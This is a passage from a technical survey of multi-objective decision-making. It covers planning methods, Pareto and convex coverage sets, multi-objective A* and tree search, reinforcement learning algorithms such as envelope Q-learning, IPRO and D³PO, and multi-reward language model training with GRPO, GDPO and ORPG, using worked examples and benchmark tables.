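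Testing only the corners is enough. Between two neighbouring corners, a single policy is the best of those known, and its score is linear in $w$. The true best score is convex in $w$, so the gap between the two scores is also convex, which means it is largest at one of the two corners. If the gap is zero at every corner, it is zero everywhere.

The same geometry limits how much better an undiscovered policy could be. The first two runs show that no policy scores above 10 on either objective. At best, an undiscovered policy could reach (10, 10), which would score 10 at $w = 0.5$, or 5 more than any known policy. The third run shows that speed and safety can't add up to more than 12. At $w = 0.6$, the best policy still possible is (10, 2), which would score 6.8 against a known 6. If the planner stopped there, the owner would lose at most 0.8 of weighted score, whatever the weights. The algorithm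 always tests the corner with the largest possible improvement next.

Exact solvers are often too slow for large problems. Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues prove that if an approximate solver always reaches at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the best score (for example, 95%), then for every choice of weights, the finished set contains a solution that reaches at least that fraction.

They tested the approximate version on road maintenance, where two contractors each had three jobs that might run late and the planner had to balance cost against traffic delays. Over 12 problems, the exact method took 40 minutes on average and found about nine policies. With 10 seconds for each run of an approximate solver, the approximate version took 65 seconds and found an optimal set in a third of cases. With 20 seconds for each run, it took 166 seconds and found one in 42% of cases. The solver had no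 known $\varepsilon$, so the guarantee did not apply, and the only way to measure the errors was to also compute the exact answer.

Roijers, Scharpff and colleagues also tried a method that samples weights from a range the decision-makers consider likely. When the range was limited to weights that favoured cost over traffic, the method's average error within that range was about a sixth lower than when it sampled from all weights.

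Optimistic linear support treats the solver as a separate part, so it benefits from any improvement in ordinary planning. Roijers's PhD thesis, *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning*, reports that this approach is faster and uses less memory than methods that build sets of vectors inside the solver, at least for moderate numbers of objectives.

Luo and Pappas's 2026 result on average-cost problems suggests a way to avoid searching over weights. Policies at neighbouring corners of the front differ in only one state, so a planner can start from one corner and test policies that change the action in a single state. With 10 states and 5 actions, each of the nearly 10 million deterministic policies has 40 such neighbours.

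### The size of the Pareto front

An owner who wants B at its original score of (4, 4), and won't accept a coin toss, needs the Pareto front, which can be far larger. Suppose the robot drives down several streets before the delivery and chooses the main road or the side street each time, with the same rewards and discount factor as before. If we count only deterministic plans, the sets grow as follows:

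| Streets | Possible plans | Plans on the Pareto front | Convex coverage set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 24 | 19 | 3 |

The convex coverage set stays at three because, under a fixed weight, the same road is best on every street. The Pareto front grows exponentially. Among plans that end with C, changing roads always exchanges two units of speed for one of safety, so none of these plans dominates another, and no plan that ends with A or B dominates them. With $n$ streets, $2^n$ plans end with C, or more than a million for 20 streets.

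When a million plans differ by tiny amounts, a planner can discard most of them. An $\varepsilon$-approximate Pareto front contains, for every possible policy, one that is at most $\varepsilon$ worse on each objective. In this example, speed is always between 0 and 20, so a planner could divide that range into 40 strips of width 0.5 and keep the safest plan in each. Any discarded plan then has a substitute that is at least as safe and less than 0.5 slower. Forty plans are enough for any number of streets, but a third objective with the same range could raise the number to 1,600.

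The planner has to discard plans during the computation because it can't list a million plans and thin them out afterwards. The errors from discarding add up, so with a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 0.05 at every backup can grow to 0.5 by the end. Roijers and colleagues describe methods by Krishnendu Chatterjee and colleagues that use linear programming to compute approximate fronts when policies may be random.

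A planner can also find the Pareto front by solving one problem at a time, if the solver doesn't just maximise a weighted sum. In Röpke's method, the solver looks for an undominated policy that beats a given reference point on every objective. Once the planner has found A and C, it can set the reference point to 0 on both speed and safety, and the solver returns B. Any other policy that scores above 0 on both is no faster and no safer than B, so the front is complete. Röpke proves bounds on the method's remaining error, as Roijers did for weighted sums, and shows that the method converges to an approximate front or, under stronger conditions, to the true one.

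### Multi-objective A* search

Many planning problems involve no chance and amount to finding a route through a graph. The usual algorithm is A*, which extends the partial route with the lowest estimated total cost. The estimate is the cost so far plus a heuristic, a quick guess at the remaining cost. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first complete route that A* selects has the lowest possible cost.

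A* with a single cost stores only the lowest-cost path to each node, but with several costs it has to store several paths, each recorded as a label with its own cost vector. Suppose three routes reach a junction with (minutes, risk) of (5, 3), (7, 1) and (8, 2), where lower is better. The search drops (8, 2) because it is worse than (7, 1) on both measures, and keeps the other two because either could become part of the best route for someone.

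Finding a complete route lets the search prune more labels. If the rest of the journey from the junction takes at least 4 minutes and adds at least 1 unit of risk, any complete route extending the label (7, 1) will total at least 11 minutes and 2 units of risk. The search can therefore discard that label once it has found a complete route at (10, 2).

NAMOA*, by Lawrence Mandow and José Luis Pérez de la Cruz, works this way for any number of costs. BOA*, published in 2020, is a faster version for two costs. It processes labels in order of their first cost, so a new label at a node is useful only if its second cost is lower than that of every earlier label there. To check this, the algorithm only needs to store the lowest second cost found so far at each node.

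Amorese and Lahijanian (2023), in *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks*, use these methods for robots with several tasks. The two objectives are the plan's total cost and a preference cost, which the user defines from the cumulative cost when the robot finishes each task. For example, a restaurant robot should serve customers in the order they arrived, but cooking several dishes together is quicker. If it finishes the first, second and third orders at cumulative costs of 20, 5 and 10, the ideal is those numbers in ascending order, 5, 10 and 20. The first order is 15 units late and the others are early, so the preference cost is 15.

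Amorese and Lahijanian offer two algorithms. One uses BOA* to find the whole Pareto front, and the other is meant to find the lowest-cost plan whose preference cost stays within a limit. They say the second always returns this plan, but the printed version can fail because it keeps only the lowest-cost path to each state. Suppose two paths reach the same state at costs of 10 and 11, with preference costs of 6 and 2, and finishing the tasks adds 3 to either preference cost. With a limit of 8, only the second path is acceptable, but the algorithm drops it if it has already found the first. Keeping both paths would avoid the error.

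Their heuristic takes each unfinished task separately, computes the cheapest way to complete it, and uses the largest of these costs. This can't overestimate, since finishing every task costs at least as much as finishing the most expensive one. They timed both algorithms on 100 random problems in a 10 × 10 grid:

| Tasks | One plan, without heuristic | One plan, with heuristic | Whole front, without heuristic | Whole front, with heuristic |
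|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.039 s | 0.0075 s | 0.041 s | 0.009 s |
| 5 | 9.0 s | 0.48 s | 10.2 s | 2.0 s |
| 8 | 1,390 s | 36.5 s | 1,860 s | 348 s |

The paper claims a speedup of up to two orders of magnitude, but the largest in these results is about 38 times for a single plan and 5 times for the whole front. The heuristic estimates the remaining cost but not the remaining preference cost, which may be one reason it helps less with the front. Each extra task multiplies the time needed to compute the front by five or six, with or without the heuristic.

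### Soft goals in classical planning

Classical planners usually read problems written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Originally, a plan had to achieve every goal in the PDDL problem to count as a solution. PDDL3, which the organisers of the 2006 planning competition introduced, also allows preferences, or soft goals, which a plan may violate for a penalty. A preference can concern the final state, such as having every parcel delivered, or the course of the plan, such as visiting the depot before the shop or never passing the school.

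The modeller sets a penalty for violating each preference, and the planner minimises the total. If the penalty is 5 for a late parcel and 2 for passing the school, the planner will send the robot past the school to deliver on time. This is a weighted sum again, and someone has to choose the penalties before planning starts.

Amorese and Lahijanian object that preferences of this kind are Boolean: a plan either satisfies them or doesn't. A parcel one minute late therefore counts the same as one an hour late. A modeller can partly avoid this by writing several preferences with different deadlines, each with its own penalty, but Amorese and Lahijanian's preference function can measure the delay directly.

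### Multi-objective tree search

When a problem has too many states to plan for all of them, an agent can plan from just its current state. Monte Carlo tree search does this by simulating many possible futures and running more simulations on the branches that look promising. With several objectives, the algorithm needs another way to decide which branches are promising.

Roijers and colleagues describe a 2013 method by Weijia Wang and Michèle Sebag that keeps an archive of the best value vectors found so far. It favours actions that would add most to the archive's hypervolume, which is the area or volume that the archive dominates. Users don't have to supply weights, and the method can find policies like B, but it assumes that actions have no random effects.

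*Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) handles tasks in which actions have random effects and the number of steps is fixed. Each node of its tree stores an estimated set of value vectors, as in convex hull value iteration, so the search covers every weighted sum of the objectives, but not the preference of an owner who insists on B. Both methods can work with a simulator that generates outcomes, even without explicit transition probabilities.

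## Learning policies for many trade-offs

Without a model to plan with, an agent has to discover the available combinations of speed and safety by trial and error. Training each new policy can take millions of steps, so learning methods try to reuse as much experience as they can. These methods are useful when priorities change after training. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot that should move fast when it has plenty of energy and efficiently when energy is short.

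### Pareto Q-learning

Q-learning, a standard method for a single objective, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows each action $a$ in each state $s$. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

In 2014, Kristof Van Moffaert and Ann Nowé replaced each number in the table with a set of value vectors. Their method, Pareto Q-learning, collects the vectors for all actions in the next state, removes the dominated ones, discounts the rest and adds the reward vector. The method resembles convex hull value iteration, but it learns from experience and keeps every undominated vector. For the delivery robot, with values written as (speed, safety), it would keep B (4, 4) as well as A (10, 0) and C (0, 10).

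Moving an estimate part of the way towards a target is easy when both are numbers, but it has no obvious meaning when the estimate is a set of three vectors and the target is a set of eleven. Pareto Q-learning avoids this problem by storing the average immediate reward separately from the set of future vectors and adding the reward to each vector only when it needs the totals.

A table becomes impractical when there are many states, and sets are hard to combine with the neural networks that usually replace tables. Hayes and colleagues knew of only an initial attempt in 2021. A network outputs a fixed number of values, while the size of a Pareto set varies from state to state. The vectors in a set also have no natural order, so a network that outputs the right vectors in a different order from the target appears wrong. Small errors can keep dominated policies in the set. B dominates the robot's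 fourth policy, D, which scores (3, 3), but if the network overestimates D's speed as 4.1, D appears undominated and the algorithm passes it on to earlier states.

### One network that takes the weights as input

A network can avoid sets by taking the weights as an extra input and returning one value vector for each action. Castelletti and colleagues did this in 2012 for the simplified reservoir, using decision trees instead of a neural network. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, developed the idea into envelope Q-learning, which trains as follows:

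1. At the start of each episode, the program draws weights at random. The agent mostly takes the actions that the network rates best for those weights and sometimes takes random ones.
2. The program stores the state, action, reward vector and next state for every step, but not the weights.
3. For each update, it draws a batch of stored steps and a new batch $W$ of weights, and pairs every step with every choice of weights.

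For weights $\mathbf{w}$, the network's estimate $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ then moves towards the target

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\ \mathbf{w}'\in W}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}')$$

The agent can use experience gathered under one trade-off to learn others, because what happens after an action doesn't depend on why the agent chose it. A trip the robot made with a weight of 0.8 on speed can also train the network for a weight of 0.2. This works only because the program stored the rewards as a vector.

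The second way is the search over $\mathbf{w}'$. Suppose the network already estimates A correctly at (10, 0) when the weight on speed is 0.8, but still outputs (3, 0) for A when the weight is 0.6. An ordinary update for 0.6 would use only the outputs for 0.6, where A scores 1.8 and B scores 4, so it would build its target on B. The envelope update also considers the output for 0.8, (10, 0), which scores 6 at a weight of 0.6, so it builds its target on A. The search could also spread an error, since one estimate that is far too high can enter the targets for many other weights.

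Yang and colleagues prove that repeating the exact update converges to the best weighted score for all weights. The proof does not cover a neural network trained on samples, so they tested the method on a "fruit tree", where the agent makes six left-or-right choices to reach one of 64 fruits. Each fruit has amounts of six nutrients and is the best choice for some weights. The envelope method scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding the optimal fruits, compared with 0.914 for a similar network without the search over $\mathbf{w}'$. On a *Super Mario* game with five objectives, the envelope method averaged 321 and the similar network averaged 163, although results varied widely between runs.

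### Populations of policies and the choice of weights

Another approach trains many separate policies and decides which to improve next. In 2020, Jie Xu and colleagues introduced a population method for simulated robots. It predicts which combinations of an existing policy and a set of weights will most improve the front, then trains those. *PA2D-MORL* divides the front into regions and randomly picks one of the better policies in each region for further training. It also finds the largest gaps in the front and fine-tunes the policies around them.

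Separate policies can each have their own network, so training one for speed doesn't have to make another less safe. But each policy needs its own storage and training, and the number of policies needed grows quickly with the number of objectives.

A third approach focuses on choosing which weights to train on next. Lucas Alegre and colleagues' GPI-LS (2023) applies the idea behind optimistic linear support to learning, and trains first on the corner weights with the largest expected improvement. Röpke distinguishes this kind of weight selection from random sampling because it is guaranteed to recover the desired set of solutions. GPI-LS also combines the policies it has already learned, using a rule called generalised policy improvement. For any weights, the agent compares every stored policy's value estimates for each action in the current state, then takes the action with the highest weighted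 value. This often gives a reasonable policy for new weights before any further training.

Apart from Pareto Q-learning, these methods normally use weighted sums, so they can't be relied on to find B. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) uses a network that takes a desired result, instead of weights, as input. An owner could ask for (4, 4) directly, but the method is designed for tasks without random effects.

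### What a score assumes about the user

The two most common measures for scoring whole sets of policies can give completely different results for B. The first is hypervolume, the area or volume that a set dominates above a chosen reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), A's rectangle is 10 wide and 0 high, so its area is 0, and C's area is also 0. B's area is 4 × 4 = 16, so the hypervolume of A, B and C is 16, all of it from B.

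The second is expected utility, the average weighted score that a user gets by choosing the best policy in the set $F$ for their weights:

$$\mathrm{EU}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in F} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\Big]$$

If the weight on speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the robot's expected utility is

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(10w,\ 4,\ 10(1-w)\big)\,dw = 7.5$$

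B adds nothing, because A or C always scores at least 5.

| Available policies | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0 | 300 | 7.5 |
| A, B and C | 16 | 316 | 7.5 |
| B alone | 16 | 196 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and C, using its average of (5, 5) | 25 | 225 | 5 |

Each measure depends on an assumption about what users want. The hypervolume of a single policy is its speed multiplied by its safety, both measured from the reference point, so it favours balanced policies. Expected utility depends on the assumption that users have weighted-sum preferences and that we know how common each preference is. The 7.5 does not reflect the preferences of an owner who judges each delivery by its lower score, because having B available raises that owner's best result from 0 to 4.

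Both measures also depend on choices that can seem minor. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) reduces B's contribution from all of the hypervolume to 5% of it. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that expected utility needs no reference point, but it needs a distribution of weights. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), on controlling humanoid robots, uses a distribution that makes extreme weights more likely. With two objectives, using that distribution here would raise the robot's expected utility from 7.5 to about 8.2 without any change in its policies.

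Many papers also report sparsity, which measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions. Lower values are supposed to be better, but *LEMUR* (2026) warns that a method can get a low value by finding only one solution.

Röpke evaluates a learned set by generating random utility functions that increase with every objective but need not be weighted sums. Each function represents one user's preferences. He then records the most utility that any of these users would lose by choosing from the learned set instead of the full Pareto front.

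### The strongest recent results

Two recent methods stand out, each suited to a different kind of user. The first is Röpke's reference-point method, described above for planning, which suits an owner who might want B. He and his colleagues published it in 2025 as IPRO (Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation). When the model is unknown, a reinforcement learning algorithm runs each search by maximising the smallest margin above the reference point, plus a small bonus for the total. With the point at (0, 0), the smallest margin is 0 for A and C and 4 for B, so the search favours B. One network takes the reference point as an input, which lets later searches build on earlier ones.

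Röpke combined IPRO with three standard algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) and compared these combinations with Pareto Conditioned Networks, GPI-LS and envelope Q-learning. The scores below, averaged over five runs, measure how far each final set was from containing a substitute for every solution on the best known front. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | Minecart (3) | MO-Reacher (4) |
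|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The front in Deep Sea Treasure bends inwards in places, so the two methods based on weighted sums were bound to miss some solutions. Yang and colleagues' version of the task had a front with no inward bends, and envelope Q-learning found nearly all of it. Minecart was designed to have a convex front, and the weighted-sum methods came closest there, but IPRO with PPO or A2C did best by Röpke's measure of the largest loss to a user.

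IPRO's main disadvantage is that it finds one policy at a time and tends to need more experience. Its guarantees also depend on each search succeeding, which a neural network can't ensure. Its weak results with DQN on two of the tasks show how much its performance depends on the search algorithm.

*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* introduces D³PO, which has the strongest results on simulated robots for users with weighted-sum preferences. D³PO trains one network that takes the weights as input, and it makes two changes to PPO. The first is to apply the weights later. PPO estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average, and stops encouraging an action once its probability has risen by a set proportion in one update. Earlier methods usually combined the advantages for all objectives before applying this limit. D³PO applies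 the limit to each objective separately and then adds the weighted results.

Suppose an action has an advantage of +3 on speed and −2 on safety, and both have a weight of 0.5. The combined advantage is +0.5, so training makes the action more likely until it reaches the limit. Under D³PO, the speed term stops raising the action's probability at the limit, but the safety term continues to lower it. The paper reports that combining the advantages early can remove 60–65% of their total size. Some of that cancellation is correct, because the signal should be zero when an action helps one objective exactly as much as it harms another and the user values them equally.

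The second change penalises the network for behaving too similarly under different weights. For nearby weights $\mathbf{w}$ and $\mathbf{w}'$, the penalty is

$$\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s,\mathbf{w})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s,\mathbf{w}')\big) - \alpha\,\|\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}'\|_1\Big)^2$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of action probabilities and $\alpha$ sets how much they should differ. This encourages a range of behaviour, but it would be a poor fit for the delivery robot, which should follow A at every weight on speed above 0.5. It suits tasks where the best behaviour changes gradually. When the researchers removed the penalty, the humanoid's front shrank to a single solution.

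They compared D³PO with five other methods, giving each the same 5 million steps of experience on these tasks:

| Task | Objectives | Best rival's expected utility | D³PO's expected utility | Gain in hypervolume over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 234 | 248 | 13% |
| Ant | 2 | 216 | 398 | 146% |
| Humanoid | 2 | 367 | 556 | 94% |
| Building control | 9 | 3,440 | 3,500 | 22% |

The gains on the ant and humanoid are large. The gain on the building is smaller than it looks from hypervolume, because hypervolume multiplies all nine objectives together. Improving each objective by 2.2% would raise hypervolume by 22%. Expected utility rose by only about 2%.

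The comparison also favours methods that learn from little data. According to the D³PO team, two of the rivals, including Xu and colleagues' population method, were originally trained on six to eight times more experience than their papers stated, because the papers did not count the experience from all of the parallel processes. With the smaller budget, Xu and colleagues' method got a hypervolume of zero on the humanoid. GPI-LS did not finish any of the tasks within five days, although it had completed all three of Röpke's. Neither set of tests compares D³PO with IPRO.

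An engineer who has already trained one robot policy for speed and another for safety may not need to start again to get policies that balance the two. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) builds a Pareto front from such specialists by reusing their policies, value estimates and stored experience. On five simulated robot tasks, it produced fronts comparable to those of established methods with 0.001% as much new experience. That figure applies when all the methods start from the same trained specialists, so it excludes the experience used to train them.

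### Agents that ignore the weights

A good set of policies is useful only if the agent follows the right one. A faulty robot might follow A when the owner gives more weight to safety and C when the owner gives more weight to speed. The set still contains A and C, so its hypervolume and its expected utility of 7.5 don't change. If we instead score the policy the robot follows for each choice of weights, the average falls to 2.5. Some papers calculate expected utility this second way, so expected utilities from different papers may not be comparable.

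de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested whether the usual measures detect this kind of failure. They trained a version of PPO that takes weights as input on three games and compared it with two agents that ignore the weights. In two of the games, ordinary PPO, which ignores them, had both the highest hypervolume and the highest expected utility.

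The researchers propose checking each objective separately, using a rank correlation between its weight and the result. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brings a better result, and −1 means it always brings a worse one. In *Tetris*, the correlations for the three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. When they changed the weights in the middle of a game to reward only rotating pieces, the agent soon rotated them much more often. In *Snake*, the correlation was 0.96 for avoiding death but −0.66 for eating the remains of other snakes, so the agent tended to eat fewer remains when eating them was given more weight.

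In the third game, a battle between teams, however, ordinary PPO had a higher expected utility than the weight-conditioned agent (2.31 versus 1.69). A user might reasonably prefer an agent that plays that much better, even if it doesn't adjust to their preferences.

### Untrained weights and many objectives

A network's output usually changes gradually as the objective weights change, but the best policy can change suddenly. The delivery robot should switch from C to A at a weight of 0.5, but a network trained at 0.4 and 0.6 may mix the two policies at weights in between. Choosing A half the time still gives a good average result. But averaging a command to steer left around an obstacle with one to steer right may send the robot straight into it. Good scores at the weights used in training therefore don't guarantee safe behaviour between them.

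A network can also learn nearly the same behaviour for all weightings of the objectives. In the D³PO comparison, several of the other methods found only one or two useful solutions for the ant and the humanoid.

Adding objectives makes it harder to train on enough different weights. With weights spaced 0.1 apart, two objectives have 11 combinations, three have 66 and nine have 43,758. Three of the five methods compared with D³PO had not finished the nine-objective building task after five days. Learning also gets harder as the number of different optimal policies grows. Yang and colleagues kept six objectives but varied the size of the fruit tree. Both networks were close to optimal with 32 fruits but did worse with 128.

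### Choosing from hundreds of policies

Even with a perfect front, the user still has to choose a policy. Someone comparing 200 policies on nine objectives would have 1,800 numbers to read. A weight-conditioned network replaces the list with nine adjustable weights, but the user then has to guess what each setting will do. Users may find it easier to set minimum results first and compare only the policies that meet them, though the minimums could rule out a policy they would have liked.

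Hayes and colleagues describe two studies that offer some evidence that comparing alternative policies is worthwhile. Both involved a wet clutch, a machine part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The 2012 study combined speed and smoothness into a single reward and got acceptable results. A 2013 study examined the policies produced by several utility functions and found some that were better than those from 2012. The 2012 engineers had no reason to look further, because they couldn't tell from a single acceptable policy that better ones existed.

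## Training language models on several rewards

A chatbot should be helpful without doing harm, and a model that solves mathematics problems should find the right answer without writing more than necessary. These objectives conflict, as objectives in robotics do. But training a large language model costs so much that developers can rarely train hundreds of policies and compare them.

### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

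A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. In the terms of an MDP, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. If the task has a checkable result, a program compares the answer with the known solution or runs the code. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to score the preferred one higher. Training then maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With several rewards, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write the usual weighted objective as

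$$J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\big[r_i(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps keep the text fluent and limits how far the language model can exploit errors in a reward model.

The classic conflict is between helpfulness and harmlessness. Rewarding helpfulness encourages thorough answers, but rewarding harmlessness encourages caution, and a model can be harmless yet useless if it refuses every request. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on both objectives in 2022, and many researchers still use their data.

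The drift penalty softens the sudden jumps that weighted sums can produce. Suppose a model can give three answers with the same scores as the delivery robot's policies, now for (helpfulness, harmlessness): A (10, 0), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10). Without the penalty, the best model switches from always giving C to always giving A as the weight on helpfulness passes 0.5. With the penalty, the best probability for each answer is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, where the score is the weighted sum. If the starting probabilities are equal and $\beta = 1$, the probability of A rises from 11% at a weight of 0.4 to 42% at 0.5 and 79% at 0.6. The probability of B still never exceeds 16%.

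### Scoring each answer against its group

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive score $A_j$ more likely and those with a negative score less likely. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for a second network that predicts rewards. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and then normalise the total.

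*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this loses information. Suppose two answers are each scored on two rewards, and each reward is either 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, their normalised scores are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second earns both, the scores are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap.

Their remedy, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

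| Total rewards of the two answers | GRPO scores | GDPO scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

A last step rescales the scores across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

GDPO doesn't recover every distinction that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the first two earn only one reward and the third earns only the other. GRPO gives all three a score of zero. GDPO gives each answer a non-zero score on each reward, but the two scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still add up to zero.

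Separate normalisation also makes the relative influence of the rewards vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt. Eight are correct, and one of those eight is the only answer that is too long. Under GRPO, the long correct answer and a short wrong answer both have a total reward of 1, so they get the same score. Under GDPO, before the final rescaling, the long correct answer gets +0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, a total of −2.78. A short wrong answer gets −0.97 and +0.25, a total of −0.72. Training therefore discourages the long correct answer far more than the short wrong one, although both rewards have a weight of 1.

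Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool use, where a model must call the right external program in the right format. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using GDPO and GRPO. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the average share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a simpler remedy, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, none of the trained model's answers had the correct format.

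They then trained three models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Across five benchmarks, models trained with GDPO went over the limit less often than those trained with GRPO in all 15 comparisons. The GDPO models were more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one. The largest difference was on AIME, a hard school competition, where the smallest model was 29.8% accurate before this training and went over the limit 91.5% of the time. GRPO cut the rate of overruns to 10.8% but lowered accuracy to 23.1%, while GDPO cut it to 6.5% and left accuracy at 29.4%. GDPO's heavy penalty for rare failures may partly explain why it enforced the limit so well.

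On programming tasks with three rewards (passing tests, staying within the length limit and running without errors), the two methods passed about the same number of tests. GDPO had fewer errors and fewer overlong answers on all four benchmarks.

Other researchers have adopted GDPO, for example to train search agents in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) and to improve image prompts in *APE* (2026). An outside comparison in *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. GDPO's mathematical answers were shorter than GRPO's, averaging 1,392 tokens against 1,568, but slightly less accurate, at 59.3% against 60.7%. On helpfulness and harmlessness, GDPO's advantage was small.

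### Combining gradients instead of scores

GDPO combines the rewards before the algorithm computes an update to the model. Other methods first compute a separate gradient for each reward, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that reward fastest. Two gradients conflict if following one would lower the other reward. Even without a conflict, a long gradient can dominate a short one when the algorithm adds them.

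Fang and colleagues' method, objective-wise reconciled policy gradient (ORPG), treats these two problems differently. It starts by measuring the lengths of the two gradients, $n_1$ and $n_2$, and the cosine $c$ of the angle between them. If $c$ is zero or positive, the gradients are compatible, and the algorithm moderates the longer one:

1. It adds the gradients to get the ordinary update, $s = n_1u_1 + n_2u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their directions.
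2. It builds a more balanced alternative, $\sqrt{n_1}\,u_1 + \sqrt{n_2}\,u_2$, and stretches it to the length of $s$. The result is $b$.
3. It mixes the two as $(1-\alpha)s + \alpha b$, with $\alpha = 0.25c$, and restores the length of $s$.

Suppose the helpfulness gradient is nine times as long as the harmlessness gradient and $c = 0.6$. The ratio of their contributions is 9 to 1 in the ordinary update and 3 to 1 in the balanced alternative. Here $\alpha$ is 0.15, so the final ratio is about 7.1 to 1.

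If $c$ is negative, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of one or both gradients. For example, let the helpfulness gradient be (3, 0) and the harmlessness gradient (−1, 2). To a first approximation, a small step changes each reward in proportion to the product of the update and that reward's gradient:

| Rule | Update | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the gradients | (2, 2) | 6 | 2 |
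| Remove the conflict from both | (2.4, 3.2) | 7.2 | 4 |
| Give helpfulness priority | (3, 2) | 9 | 1 |

Part of the improvement comes from the last two updates being longer than the first. When one objective has priority, the algorithm leaves its gradient unchanged and removes only the opposing part of the other gradient. Fang and colleagues treat helpfulness and harmlessness as equals and use the symmetrical rule for them.

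They trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 100 steps and tested it on 17,243 prompts from three datasets. The scores are averages over the datasets and three training runs:

| Method | Usefulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| ORPG without the conflict rule | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

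Most of the gain in usefulness comes from moderating the longer gradient. About half the gain in harmlessness was already present when the algorithm simply added the separate gradients, so that half must come from other parts of the set-up. ORPG applied the conflict rule in only 6.5% of updates, because the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients pointed in compatible directions through most of training. The main difficulty in this experiment, then, was that one objective's gradient outweighed the other's.

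It is less clear why such a mild adjustment helps so much. Fang and colleagues show that the training signal for usefulness stayed stronger late in training, but this could be either a cause or a result of the improvement. The method also has to compute a full gradient for each reward and use extra memory to store it, and they have implemented it only for two rewards.

Two other recent methods differ in how much they protect a losing objective. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, train directly on people's choices between answers, without a reward model. They correct the weighted gradient towards whichever objective would otherwise improve least, but cap each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for it. If a user gives harmlessness a weight of 0.2 and the correction would give it 0.7, the cap reduces that to 0.2. They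 prove that the method can settle only at a point where the ordinary weighted loss is also stationary, so the correction affects the path of training more than the kind of point it reaches.

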